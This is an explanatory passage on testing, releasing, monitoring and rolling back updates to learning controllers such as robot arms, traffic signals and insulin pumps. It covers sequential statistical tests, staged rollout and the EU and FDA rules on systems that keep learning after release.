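A regression suite is a fixed set of cases that a team reruns on every version. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building one for language-model software from core tasks and earlier failures. The suite compares versions by whether they break a constraint, without requiring identical output. That suits controllers too, since two phases can be equally good. A suite can show that known faults have not returned, but relying on it to catch new faults assumes they will resemble old ones. The 3/n bound doesn't apply to it, because the team picked the cases instead of drawing them at random from ordinary operation.

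### Freezing and screening a candidate

Control software makes it easy to skip testing altogether. MathWorks' *Examine Approaches to Fine Tune a Deployed Policy* describes a setup in which a desktop computer learns from a controller's data and periodically sends it new parameters, which the controller uses without an acceptance test. MathWorks does recommend intermediate checks, such as running the finished code against a simulated machine, but it illustrates them with a policy that does not need to learn after deployment.

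A safer arrangement keeps updates from reaching the controller until they pass testing. The learner can continue training, but the team copies one set of parameters as a candidate for release and keeps it fixed throughout the tests. The team also has to freeze everything needed to interpret those parameters. Gao and colleagues use the example of a fleet of robots that open sample vials. If new parameters were installed with an old convention for encoding movements, a useful correction could become an unintended movement.

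The team should set the pass criteria before it sees any results. *ROBOGATE* (2026) requires a robot that picks up objects to meet five criteria: at least 92% successful grasps, no collisions, at most 3% of objects dropped, a cycle time no more than 10% above the baseline, and at most 20% more missed grasps than the baseline. The number of trials matters as much as these limits. A robot that collides in 1% of runs has a 61% chance of completing 50 runs without a collision. A robot whose true grasp success rate is 95% will miss the 92% standard in about one in ten 50-run tests.

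Next, the team recreates each past failure and checks what the candidate does. A recording can test the candidate only up to its first decision that differs from the recorded one, so a simulator has to generate what happens after that.

Qin and colleagues measured both kinds of error for such a gate, which decided whether to promote a new version based on its performance in held-out simulated episodes. The gate stopped all 12 versions they had deliberately made faulty, but also rejected 22.5% of sound ones. They acknowledge that the way they calibrated the gate nearly guaranteed that it would stop the faulty versions. Even without that problem, 12 versions are a small sample. By the clean-record calculation, the result is compatible with a gate that misses up to 22% of faulty versions.

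### Running beside the live version

A candidate that passes can then run in shadow mode, where it receives live sensor data and records what it would do while the current version stays in control. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) includes this stage in a release system for a robot arm, between validation and a limited live trial.

A traffic light that decides every ten seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day. If the candidate version differs from the current one on 2% of them, the team has about 173 disagreements to examine. An automatic check can sort these by likely importance, but a person should judge the serious ones, since Wan and colleagues found that judgements that take less effort to obtain tend to be less trustworthy. Comparing the candidate's choices with the operator's overrides is also useful, because the candidate may have chosen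 the same action before she did.

Shadow mode, like recorded data, cannot show what would happen if the candidate's actions were carried out. This is a greater problem for a robot arm, because a single different movement would leave it in a different position.

### Comparing two versions with few trials

In the next stage, the candidate acts under supervision, in trials that alternate with trials of the current version. Trials are expensive, so engineers want to check the results as they arrive and stop early. An ordinary statistical test gives misleading results when used this way. Someone who checks a test at the 5% significance level ten times during the comparison, and stops at the first significant result, will find a difference between two equal versions about 19% of the time.

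Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, confirmed in simulation that repeating a standard test in this way breaks its error limit. They designed a sequential test that keeps to the limit however often the team looks, up to a maximum number of trials set in advance. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use a simpler rule that also handles partial scores. It keeps a running total of evidence, X, which starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

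$$X_{n+1} = X_n\,\big[\,1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\,\big]$$

Here r_new and r_old are the two versions' scores, between 0 and 1, and ξ sets how much each result counts. X behaves like the money of a gambler who bets part of it on the candidate in each round. If the candidate is no better than the old version, she cannot expect to gain, and the chance that she ever multiplies her money by 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop when X reaches 20 and conclude that the candidate is better, with at most a 5% chance of declaring an improvement when there is none.

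With ξ = 0.5, X rises by 50% when only the candidate succeeds, falls by 50% when only the old version does, and otherwise stays the same. Eight wins and no losses bring X to 25.6, which is enough. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins.

The number of pairs depends heavily on the difference between the versions. The estimates below divide ln 20 by the average growth of ln X per pair:

| Old version succeeds | Candidate succeeds | ξ | Pairs needed |
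|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 92% | 0.5 | About 23 |
| 59% | 68% | 0.5 | X tends to shrink |
| 59% | 68% | 0.19 | About 340 |

A stake sized for a large difference therefore loses money when the difference is small, even though the candidate is better. The 2026 method adjusts ξ as results come in, using only earlier pairs.

Experiments on real robots showed the same contrast. In the 2025 study, a policy for folding a towel succeeded in 56% of 50 trials, and a version with more training succeeded in 92%. Sequential tests would have settled the comparison after 17 to 23 trials of each. Another policy was tested in two settings that differed in how often distracting objects were present, and its success rates were 59% and 68%. The tests remained undecided after 100 trials in each setting, and Snyder and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of that size would require allowing up to about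 500 trials. An undecided test doesn't show that the success rates are equal.

Giving partial credit for completed steps reduces the number of trials a test needs. For five tasks on real robots, a conventional plan used 500 trials in total. Sequential testing needed 376 when each trial was scored as a success or failure, and 286 when it was scored by how many steps the robot completed. One task remained undecided under both scoring methods. A candidate can complete more steps while also breaking more cups, so harm still needs a separate limit.

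For many updates, the team wants to show that the candidate is not appreciably worse, for example when it fixes a rare fault. It can add the largest acceptable loss, m, to the difference in scores:

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\,\big[\,1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}} + m)\,\big]$$

If both versions succeed 90% of the time, showing that the candidate is no more than five percentage points worse takes about 440 pairs of trials. A team that releases a version every evening cannot run that many on one robot.

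All these methods assume independent trials. Matching the starting conditions within each pair helps, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 as the number of matched pairs needed to detect a 20-point difference. It also describes a team that randomised the order of the policies and hid from evaluators which one was running. Hiding this matters here because a supervisor who distrusts the new version may take over sooner. Adding simulated trials can reduce the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter if simulated and real results agree closely, but not at all if they are unrelated.

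### Releasing to a few units

Gao and colleagues recommend supervised trials on units that span the intended hardware and workload, including repeated cycles with warm motors. A version that passes these trials can go to a small part of the fleet. In a city with 1,000 junctions, running the new version at ten would give 240 junction-hours a day and reach 3,000 in 12.5 days. If it failed at all ten, a control room that can run 30 junctions by hand could cope. The city should choose busy and quiet junctions in different districts, and keep similar ones on the old version for comparison.

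Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, tested candidate policies while a robot kept working. Their system retrains a policy on its own successful movements, then tries the candidate for up to 25 episodes with the old policy ready to take over. Because the old policy can complete a task after the candidate fails, the system judges the candidate's individual skills as well as whether the task was completed. It rejected 5 of 12 candidates.

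Across ten simulated tasks, the final systems succeeded in 73.8% of new tests, compared with 65.8% for releasing every update without checks and 64.8% for never updating the policy. Six tasks ended with an updated policy, but on three of those the system did worse than the one that never updated, by 6, 14 and 18 percentage points. Over half of the total gain came from one block-sorting task on which the comparison system had fallen to a 6% success rate. Each method had only one learning run per task, so chance may explain much of the difference.

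Twenty-five episodes are too few to detect a moderate fault reliably. The system tolerates a drop of ten points in task success. If the old policy has a 70% success rate, a candidate with a 50% success rate would still pass this check about 21% of the time, and one as good as the old policy would fail it about 10% of the time. The review of individual skills may catch some of the bad candidates, but a language model does that review, and its work also needs checking.

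### What to record and when to withdraw

*RoboLineage* (2026) describes a record that links each robot policy to its training data, its parent version and its test results, including the phase of the task in which each failure occurred. The system recommends whether to deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data, and a person confirms the decision. For a controller that learns from supervisors, the log should contain:

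- a digital fingerprint of the policy, its parent version, the training data and the safety filter, so that nobody can confuse two versions;
- the feedback used in the update, and who gave it;
- the pass criteria, with the date on which the team fixed them, and every test result, including those of rejected candidates;
- which version controlled each unit at each moment, with the actions proposed and executed;
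- takeovers, filter corrections, harm and complaints, and who approved or withdrew the version.

The team should also write down in advance what will make it withdraw a version. A single injury that the controller may have caused, or a single broken safety rule, should be enough. For more common events, the limit has to balance false alarms against delay. Suppose the ten trial junctions previously averaged four takeovers a day in total, and the team withdraws the version after any day with ten or more. If takeovers occur independently, a version that keeps the old rate would trigger a false alarm about once in four months. A version that doubles the rate would reach the limit in three or four days on average.

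A falling takeover rate doesn't prove safety, because the operators may have stopped watching, so the team also needs limits on queues, filter corrections and near misses. Automatic monitors can miss faults too. Qin and colleagues monitored versions after promotion with a detector for drops in performance. It caught 9 of 12 faulty versions, and the three it missed came from the same training seed, so the misses were not independent.

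### What rollback can restore

Returning to the previous version needs practice. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns software agents, recommends treating rollback as a tested recovery procedure. The team saves the old version along with the settings, stored memory and connected software it needs. For robots, Gao and colleagues add a calibration check and a physical acceptance test before the machine returns to service. The switch also has to wait for a safe moment, such as the end of a signal phase or after the robot has put down its load.

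After a rollback, the old version may no longer work well. As Qin and colleagues point out, rollback restores a policy's parameters but not the conditions in which it performed well. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested rollback after sensor noise, slower motors and other changes had disturbed a newly activated version, and found that it succeeded in 79.6% of attempts. A team should therefore keep testing its fallback under current conditions and have a simpler one ready, such as a fixed timetable for a traffic light.

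Rolling back a controller update cannot undo physical harm the update has already caused. Gao and colleagues observe that a spilled sample stays lost, and a dose of insulin keeps working for hours after the pump returns to its old program. The team releasing the update therefore has to identify irreversible actions before release and set stricter limits on them.

People's habits also persist after a version is withdrawn. Drivers who switched to a side street because its lights had become quicker will keep arriving there after the old timings return. Operators may have stopped checking a movement that the withdrawn version handled well but the restored one does not. Zhang and colleagues address a similar problem in software: after each policy change, their system marks any stored advice not to use the policy as unverified, so that it will test the advice again. Operators similarly need a briefing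 on which version is running and which of its faults have returned.

### What European law asks

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) allows high-risk systems to keep learning after release. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The side street that draws more drivers each time it gets more green time is arguably an example.

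A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements of the EU AI Act, and Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. A provider could therefore document a plan for monthly retraining on operators' overrides, including its limits and tests, and release each version under the original assessment.

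The Act does not set a failure rate or a number of test episodes. Annex IV requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical means of keeping the system compliant. A plan that only said the policy would be retrained on feedback would probably not meet this requirement, because it would not limit how the policy could change.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For uses listed in the Act, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The list includes safety components in road traffic management, which may or may not cover a particular signal controller. For AI in products the Act covers through EU product-safety laws, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

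The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which covers many robots, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess the hazards they can foresee from a machine's intended "self-evolving behaviour". The control system of such a machine must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.

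These rules fit a design in which the policy learns inside a fixed safety filter. If the safety function itself relies on self-evolving machine learning, an independent body must assess it. The regulation also requires a log of safety software versions, which manufacturers must be able to produce for five years after each upload.

### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, a 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI, first issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the changes, include a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol should state the acceptance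 criteria in advance.

The guidance covers automatic and manual updates, and changes that differ between hospitals or patients. It could therefore allow a device to keep learning if the manufacturer can specify the changes and show how it will test them. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

The iLet Bionic Pancreas, an insulin-dosing system from Beta Bionics, shows how regulators can assess a controller that adapts to its user. Engineers designed the rules by which it adjusts insulin to a person's glucose readings, rather than training it by offline reinforcement learning. The FDA cleared it in May 2023 for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes.

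| Part of the system | What may change in use |
|---|---|
| Background, correction and meal doses | The device adapts them to the user's glucose readings |
| Glucose target | The user can have one of three levels: 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL |
| Information about meals | The user announces a meal as usual, larger or smaller |
| Rules for adapting the doses | Nothing; a change to the rules is a change to the device and may need FDA review |

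The main evidence comes from the Bionic Pancreas Research Group's *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022). For 13 weeks, 219 people used the bionic pancreas and 107 continued their usual care. Glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood glucose over recent months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. Both groups spent about the same share of time at dangerously low glucose levels.

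The trial was less informative about rare harm. Severe low-glucose events occurred at a rate of 17.7 per 100 person-years with the device (about ten events) and 10.8 with usual care (about three). The difference could easily be chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase. Withdrawal would also be awkward, because many ordinary pumps require users to count the carbohydrates in their meals, which iLet users do not do.

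The trial tested the adaptation rules, not one fixed set of doses. Each participant's device started with only their body weight and arrived at its own doses, so the results cover 219 separate outcomes of the same rules. A clean record across many versions provides similar evidence, but the trial's evidence is stronger because the rules stayed fixed and a bad adaptation could affect only one person. A city could run a comparable trial by freezing its training procedure and using it to fine-tune a separate policy at each of 219 junctions. If the junctions shared one policy, the trial would cover only one outcome of the procedure, however many hours of traffic it included.
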